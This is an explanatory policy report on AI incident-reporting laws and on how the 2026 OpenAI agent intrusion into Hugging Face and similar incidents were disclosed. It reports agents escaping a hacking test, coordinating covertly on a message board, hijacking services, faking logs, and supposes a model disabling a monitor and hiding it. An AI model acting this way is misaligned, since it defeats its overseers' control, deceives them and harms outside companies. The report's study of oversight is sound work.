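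| State's annual report | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for safety staff | Yes | None in the Act |

New York's 72-hour period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its determination.

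New York's new office can issue regulations that require more reports or publications, including information about what happened after an incident. California's law gives its emergency office no comparable general power. Large developers must register with the New York office and pay a share of its costs. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's public-records law, as they are from California's.

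One of the RAISE Act's four original requirements was that companies not fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text includes neither that protection nor an internal reporting channel.

The Act leaves in place other laws that protect safety staff in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because the danger need not threaten 50 people. But section 740 is a general law, and it doesn't require an AI company to pass an employee's warning on to its directors.

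### Serious incidents in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, pose this risk. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most other harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, must be reported within five days under the code, even if nobody has been injured.

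EU law also places the duty on the company, but it gives individuals more protection for speaking out. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act protects public disclosure of this kind. However, the directive's protection depends on a breach of the law, so a researcher worried about a lawful but dangerous model could be unprotected.

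### A dangerous finding that harmed nobody

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, with both state laws in force, a safety researcher at a large frontier developer finishes testing an unreleased model and finds that it can give expert-level help in making a dangerous pathogen. The model has not left the company, and nobody has been hurt.

California does not require an incident report for the finding because nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model, no catastrophic risk has materialized, and the model has not deceived its developer. New York uses the same definition of an incident, so it doesn't require a report either. The finding is not a serious incident in the EU, but a company that follows the code of practice must describe its risk assessment to the AI Office before releasing the model there.

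The states could still learn of the result in other ways. If the company uses the model internally and assesses the catastrophic risk of doing so, both states should receive a summary, usually within about three months. But a model that can help with a pathogen is mostly dangerous if outsiders can use it, so the company might leave this risk out of an assessment of internal use. If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If it abandons the model, the states may never learn of the result.

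In California, the researcher could use the anonymous channel, and the directors would have to see the disclosure. Going to the attorney general would be harder to justify while the model sat unused on a secure server, because it might not yet pose a specific and substantial danger. The researcher would have a much stronger case for going to the attorney general if the executives planned to release the model without safeguards.

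Now suppose that the model was doing ordinary coding work when it switched off a monitor and altered the logs to hide this from the company. Again, nobody was hurt. This could be a critical safety incident in both states, because the model used deception outside a test designed to elicit it. If the company had established all this by March 1, it would owe New York a report by Thursday, March 4, and California one by Tuesday, March 16. But it would owe these reports only if it concluded that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, a judgment the company makes itself.

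### How California has read the definition

California has already had to apply its definition to a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. (The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation of the attack.)

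According to KQED, SB 53 did not require a report because the intrusion had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is doubtful. Mission Local reported that some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

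Snow may still have been right if the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is hard to argue when a swarm of agents broke into another company, but the word "materially" allows that reading. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". However, the Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so a recommendation to change the definition of a critical safety incident would have to come from elsewhere. Ziosi (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needed to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

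### Industry's objections

When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it risked "squeezing out startups" and entrenching the largest companies. He also predicted "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to follow (Fortune, 2025). Several AI companies had lobbied against the bill with similar arguments, though Anthropic endorsed it.

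Wiener mainly replied that leading developers had already promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols. SB 53 would turn these promises into law "to establish a level playing field", according to his press release from the California State Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reported that he also welcomed the opposition as a sign that the law was "actually doing something".

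The startup argument is weak against SB 53. The most demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and few startups train models with more than 10^26 operations. Companies below that revenue that do train such models must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, which takes little work.

The patchwork argument is stronger. Illinois passed its own law in 2026, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The cost of complying with both California's and New York's laws looks modest so far, because a company can prepare one report and meet the 72-hour deadline. That cost would grow if states began to define incidents differently. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised the same concern about two further California laws that Newsom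 signed on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both of these laws, which set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029.

OpenAI had by then also changed its position on SB 53. It opposed the bill in 2025 but asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face intrusion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI said the state should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

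Others object that SB 53 requires too little. Unlike the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, it doesn't require outside audits. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the vetoed bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

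### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI. States that did not comply risked losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act that month anyway.

An executive order can pressure a state but can't repeal its laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, makes this argument about federal agencies too and has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order.

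Congress can override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local wrote about the hearing.

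The California and New York laws both let a state office accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of every report, but California would not, so Californian officials could end up knowing less about incidents than they do now.

Safety staff could lose more from broad federal preemption than from a federal standard that replaced only the company's duty to report incidents, which would leave California's protections for employees in place. Broad preemption could remove those protections unless Congress exempted them or wrote its own. Staff would then probably have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which apply to every industry and don't require anyone to tell the directors about employees' concerns.

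## How the AI intrusions of 2026 were disclosed

California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI gave access, so the case shows what a company discloses when it can largely decide for itself.

OpenAI's agents broke in to look for information about the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the intrusion, and told the public the next day. By then, OpenAI staff had been seeing warning signs for eight weeks, but the public did not hear about those signs until August.

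### From the first warning to the public notice

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to similar activity; on-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
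| July 5 | A second alert shows that agents have taken over an internal service, which OpenAI takes offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent it can't identify |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A third alert starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
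| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the customer inquiry to July 16 instead. On either date, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it asked the victim whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

The responders in June had worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. Two groups of employees had seen the message board by July 5, when the more serious alert came. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it then or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Internal reporting had failed before anyone had to decide whether to tell outsiders. The tests resumed four days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI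 has since conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### Counting the days

How quickly OpenAI disclosed the problem depends on which moment counts as the discovery:

| What OpenAI had noticed | Date | Days until it told Hugging Face | Days until it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized messages and internet access | May 26 | 55 | 56 |
| Similar activity during a hacking test | June 27 | 23 | 24 |
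| Agents' control of an internal service | July 5 | 15 | 16 |
| The alert that led to the final investigation | July 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | July 20 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows show how long OpenAI knew something about its agents that outsiders did not. They don't measure a delay in warning Hugging Face, because the agents had not yet broken into its production systems.

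For three other recipients, there are no public dates to count from:

- **The board.** OpenAI writes that its response teams reported regularly to executives, and that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the fixes. It doesn't give the date on which the committee first heard of the intrusion.
- **California.** Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico story. That doesn't establish who contacted whom, or when.
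- **Law enforcement.** A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reported in July. The FBI had in any case heard about the attack well before OpenAI realized what its agents had done, according to Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, a summary of the news agency's reporting.

The published accounts don't show any of OpenAI's safety staff pressing for or against disclosure. The on-call advice in June was about whether to stop a test, not whether to tell anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) observed that OpenAI employees were among the people asking questions about the breach online after the public notice. That suggests some of them wanted to know more, but it is weak evidence of what anyone said inside the company.

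### What came out later

In the company's first public reaction to the breach, Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Three days after the notice, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing pressure on OpenAI to disclose much more. The following week, Hugging Face published a full technical account, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

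OpenAI's notice said that its security team had found unusual activity, but not when. Reuters then reported that the agents had gone unnoticed for days. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's own report later confirmed the story's main point, since the third alert came six days after the intrusion ended.

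Other facts emerged one at a time. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that two employees told a security conference on August 5 that the events dated back to May 7. One of them, Eric Wallace, works on alignment and safety. The talk came 71 days after the internal team's observation in May. The list of key events in OpenAI's August report starts earlier, on April 20.

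The press revealed at least one incident. After OpenAI published its 37-page report, Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local.

A company can revise its account of an incident without having concealed anything. Hugging Face revised its account several times. It added findings about customer content on July 27, later corrected the length of the attack, and on July 30 corrected what it had written about third parties, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI was also still investigating in August, but its staff had handled the June and July alerts when they came in, so the company could probably have mentioned those sooner.

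### What METR could see and publish

OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

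OpenAI set the scope. The investigators had seven questions and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how well the company investigated and planned to fix the problem. The May events and the July 19 alert were also out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their report therefore can't confirm most of the dates in the timeline above, which still depend on OpenAI's account.

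The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. Their right to publish was therefore limited, but it let them tell readers when something important was missing.

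The investigators took no payment and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Commenters on a copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, questioned the investigation's independence. One argued that OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. Another pointed out that the team had used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense.

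The narrow scope of METR's work looks like a bigger problem than the redactions, since its findings were unflattering to OpenAI despite its dependence on the company. An inspector general can open a review of what officials knew and when, and in most agencies the head is not allowed to stop it, but METR could answer only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to. In July, METR had asked for something broader, urging companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

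### California's lawsuit

State officials had to ask for information that no incident report had given them. In an August 4 letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), several state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws and asked it to preserve its records. Mission Local reported that members of Congress also demanded documents, with little success. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

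California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but no claim that OpenAI missed a deadline under SB 53. This is consistent with the emergency office's view that no report was due.

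California alleges in its suit that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organizations, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment. It complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. It also promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The statement, as Smalley quotes it, doesn't directly address the complaint about the subpoenas.

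These are allegations, and a developer can lose control of an agent in a test without the agent reaching another company. But if the figure is right, the public knows about only a small share of the cases. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so OpenAI may not have had to report most of them. The state learned the number through an investigation it opened after Hugging Face and OpenAI had gone public.

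California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000, so an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more. But a court could count the violations differently.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July, KQED warned that other developers' silence did not prove they had avoided similar failures. By the end of September, Meta and Google had both confirmed intrusions of their own.

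Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's notice. By September 9 it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had misbehaved by pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The assessment does not cover a separate Claude incident that British government testers first reported.

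Meta disclosed a similar event within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CNN covered it in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's confirmation in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

None of the events at Anthropic and Meta triggered California's reporting duty either. The dates above are disclosure dates, so they don't show how long each company had known. The close timing of the disclosures suggests that OpenAI's announcement led others to check their own tests or publish what they already had, but the companies may also have been running similar tests on similarly capable models around the same time.

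Relying on voluntary disclosure also rewards companies that disclose little. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company that offers information will face more scrutiny than one that cooperates less. OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out is a version of this argument, but the complaint is weaker against a suit that accuses the company of deceiving the public and withholding evidence.

### What a seven-day duty would have changed

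Suppose OpenAI had been required to report a serious problem to a regulator within seven days of discovering it, much as an agency head must forward a seven-day letter. If July 20 counts as the date of discovery, the report would have been due on July 27, six days after OpenAI disclosed the problem publicly, so the requirement would not have sped up disclosure.

Starting the seven-day reporting period earlier makes more difference. If it ran from the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on July 4, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. If it ran from the internal team's observation in May, the report would have been due about June 2. A regulator who read either report might have asked whether it was safe to keep running the tests.

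For that to happen, the duty would have had to cover agents that escaped without hurting anyone, which SB 53 mostly doesn't. The regulator would have had to understand the report and act on it quickly, which in June meant over a holiday weekend. Somebody at OpenAI would also have had to recognize the problem as reportable, since a deadline for the company is of little use if the people who see the first signs don't pass them up. The on-call staff in June thought the test could go on, so they are unlikely to have thought of calling the state.

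Arnold and Llerena would fix the first of these problems by requiring companies to report events that are unexpected or reveal a failure of safety or security, even if they cause no harm. They think companies could report many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, on a slower timetable that lets them deal with the damage first, perhaps after sending a brief notice. Hugging Face's corrections support this view, since a full account written in the first week would have contained errors. The case for waiting is weaker for the warnings in May and June, when an early report might have helped prevent the damage.

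The contents of a report may matter as much as its date, but state laws require reports to include very little. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask whether a company has had similar incidents before. A truthful answer in late July would have revealed the May and June events before OpenAI described them at a conference.

Better information might also have helped the state apply its own definition. The emergency office gave its view of SB 53 on August 10, and METR's evidence that agents had faked parts of their transcripts came out 16 days later. That evidence makes deception easier to show, but the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

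Neither Hugging Face nor the public would have learned anything from a confidential report to a regulator alone. California's law doesn't require a company to notify the victim, so Hugging Face would still have depended on OpenAI or a willing official to warn it.

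## What AI companies publish about safety and what secrecy holds back

A report to a regulator can stay confidential, so the public depends mostly on what AI companies publish. They publish a good deal, some of it unflattering. But each company decides what to leave out, and the employees who know what is missing have usually agreed to keep it confidential.

### System cards, risk reports and incident accounts

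A system card, which a company publishes with a new model, describes the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. A risk report, such as those Anthropic issues every few months, gives the company's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. An incident account, such as OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, explains what went wrong.

California's SB 53 now requires some of this disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also include in theirs summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can put all of this in its system card and has a lot of freedom over the level of detail.

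The company controls most of these documents from the first draft to the last cut, unlike an agency under audit:

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who may cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The company's staff | The company | The company |
| Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's experts | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Anthropic |
| Outside review of that report (March 2026) | METR | METR, but Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic, though METR could disclose the cuts |
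| Company's incident account | The company's staff | The company | The company |
| Inspector general's audit | The inspector general's staff | The inspector general | The inspector general, who must respect secrecy laws and post the rest within three days |

Even members of Congress can have trouble getting more than a company has published. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic about the intrusions by its models and requested the logs. Anthropic answered two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote back that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized container. Anthropic could decline because Casar's letter was a request, not a subpoena.

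### Five redactions in a risk report

In early 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. METR received the text on February 11, asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences.

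Anthropic removed five passages from the public version and gave a reason for each in a footnote:

| Anthropic's reason | Passages | METR's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property protection | 4 | Appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property |
| Public safety | 1 | "Public safety and operational security" would be a better label |

METR asked whether each redaction reasonably balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. It concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's own conclusions. METR (2025) had likewise found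 the redactions in an earlier pilot report justified on balance.

These comments are useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a black bar hides a training method or a bad test result. They also take up little space. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

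A nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic limited METR's independence. The agreement let Anthropic redact METR's review of Opus 4.6 or block its publication. Anthropic did not block the review and only had METR reword one minor point about how the model's training had changed. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

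A review also depends on someone requesting it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trustees could have requested a review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not, and he urges them to do so next time.

### Omissions that nobody marks

The five redactions were only part of what Anthropic had left out. It also told METR things in private correspondence that were not in the risk report at all, and METR did not assess whether each of them belonged there. For example:

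- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Staff made a basic check of those by hand.
- A test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported.

The second item made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Anthropic had little obvious reason to conceal either item, and the second was partly in its favor. The report's authors may have left these details out because they thought them unimportant. But readers can't tell from an omission that something is missing, as they can from a redaction. The public knows about these two omissions because METR wrote about them with Anthropic's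 permission.

A summary can also mislead when all the facts are public. Anthropic's risk report relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic disclosed this in a separate document, the system card. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the employees, though it couldn't tell how much.

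METR still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who judges a model before its release doesn't have that evidence.

### What counts as a trade secret

Federal law defines trade secrets broadly. Under section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify if secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Information that others could readily discover by proper means doesn't qualify.

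A new training method easily fits the definition of a trade secret. A record of failed experiments may fit too, since it could save a competitor from repeating them. A finding that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers fits less well, because disclosing it would hurt the company mainly by alarming customers and regulators. But a company can call a document a trade secret without anyone's approval, and a court will normally review that label only if there is a lawsuit. An employee deciding whether to disclose something has to guess how a court would rule.

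In 2016 Congress created an immunity for some disclosures, in section 1833(b) of the same title. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret if they do so:

1. in confidence;
2. to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer;
3. solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case under similar precautions. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can still sue the person for taking a secret but can't collect extra damages or legal fees.

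For AI safety staff, the third condition is the most restrictive, because a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. California bars retaliation for certain disclosures about catastrophic dangers even when the conduct is legal, but the federal immunity does not clearly cover trade secrets in those disclosures. Section 1833(b) also refers only to trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract, although courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime to the authorities. The section does not protect anyone who gives a secret to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

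### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

A confidentiality agreement restricts what a person may reveal, while a non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism. A former researcher bound only by a confidentiality agreement may call a company reckless but may not publish the internal test result that convinced them. Someone who signed a non-disparagement agreement may have to keep quiet even if their criticism rests entirely on public documents.

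Companies have good reasons for confidentiality agreements, since they could hardly give researchers access to unreleased models without them. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to defend at a company whose products might endanger the public, because they protect its reputation even from criticism that reveals no secrets.

An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to impede anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. California restricts agreements that would stop workers from discussing unlawful conduct in the workplace. Neither rule gives researchers a general right to publish safety findings.

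OpenAI's exit agreements caused a dispute over these limits in 2024. In May, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which they could not acknowledge having signed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign.

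OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the agreements. Never carrying out the threat is only a partial defense, because a former employee who kept quiet to protect their equity would not have found out whether OpenAI would act on it. In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged people from going to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

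### Commercial value, security and embarrassment

Companies withhold safety information for at least three reasons, which can be separated by who would cause the harm if it came out. If a competitor could copy a method, the reason is commercial. If an attacker could use the details to steal a model, get around its safeguards or make a weapon, the reason is security. If the harm would come from customers, investors or regulators learning that the company had made a mistake, the reason is embarrassment.

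California's SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It does not allow redactions merely to avoid embarrassment. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the state attorney general could later check whether it had hidden a bad result by calling it a trade secret.

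One finding often gives a company several of these reasons. A test showing that a model can help make a pathogen could reveal how the company tests its models, point an attacker toward a useful technique and delay a profitable release. The company could deal with the first two problems by publishing the conclusion without the method. If it withholds the conclusion as well, it should have to explain what a competitor or an attacker would learn from it.

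The redaction rule doesn't apply to findings that a company never puts in the document. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a serious omission, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Someone would also have to know about the omission to complain about it.

### Meta's research on young users

The most serious recent allegations of suppressed research at a frontier AI developer are about virtual reality. On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its headsets. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given internal documents to Congress.

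They described lawyers who screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on sensitive subjects. In one case, Sattizahn took part in an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, his superiors ordered the researchers to delete the recording and the written record of what the boy had said.

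Meta called the allegations nonsense and said the employees had selected documents to create a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and well-being. It also argued that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's verifiable consent.

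Privacy is a legitimate reason for secrecy beyond the usual three, and it might explain why a recording was deleted. It is a weaker reason for removing an anonymous note that a child had been propositioned, if one was removed. The 180 figure shows that Meta allowed research on these subjects, but the researchers also complained about what lawyers did to studies before and after approval.

An inspector general who closed a review like this without publishing it would have to describe it to Congress in the next semiannual report. Meta had no comparable duty to tell anyone outside the company that a study existed, so senators learned about the alleged deletion from employees who came forward.

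### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, according to people familiar with the matter. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company that September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as an advocate for OpenAI.

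Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution and should also build solutions to the problems it studied. OpenAI pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research.

Kwon's argument is a reasonable case for doing more than research. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold a finding until a solution exists, since outsiders might help find one. Still, the public evidence is thin, consisting mainly of former insiders' descriptions of the atmosphere, with no suppressed paper that others could read. The Greek Courier's *Morning Overview* (2025) suggested that OpenAI might publicly stress how AI helps workers while its internal models predicted job losses, but this is commentary on the dispute and weak evidence of such a gap.

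Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), saying that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish, and that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI felt a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The pattern is more credible because the two accounts come from different people working on different subjects, but both people had left unhappy with the company.

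### Three dismissals over sensitive information

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, identified them from press reports as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

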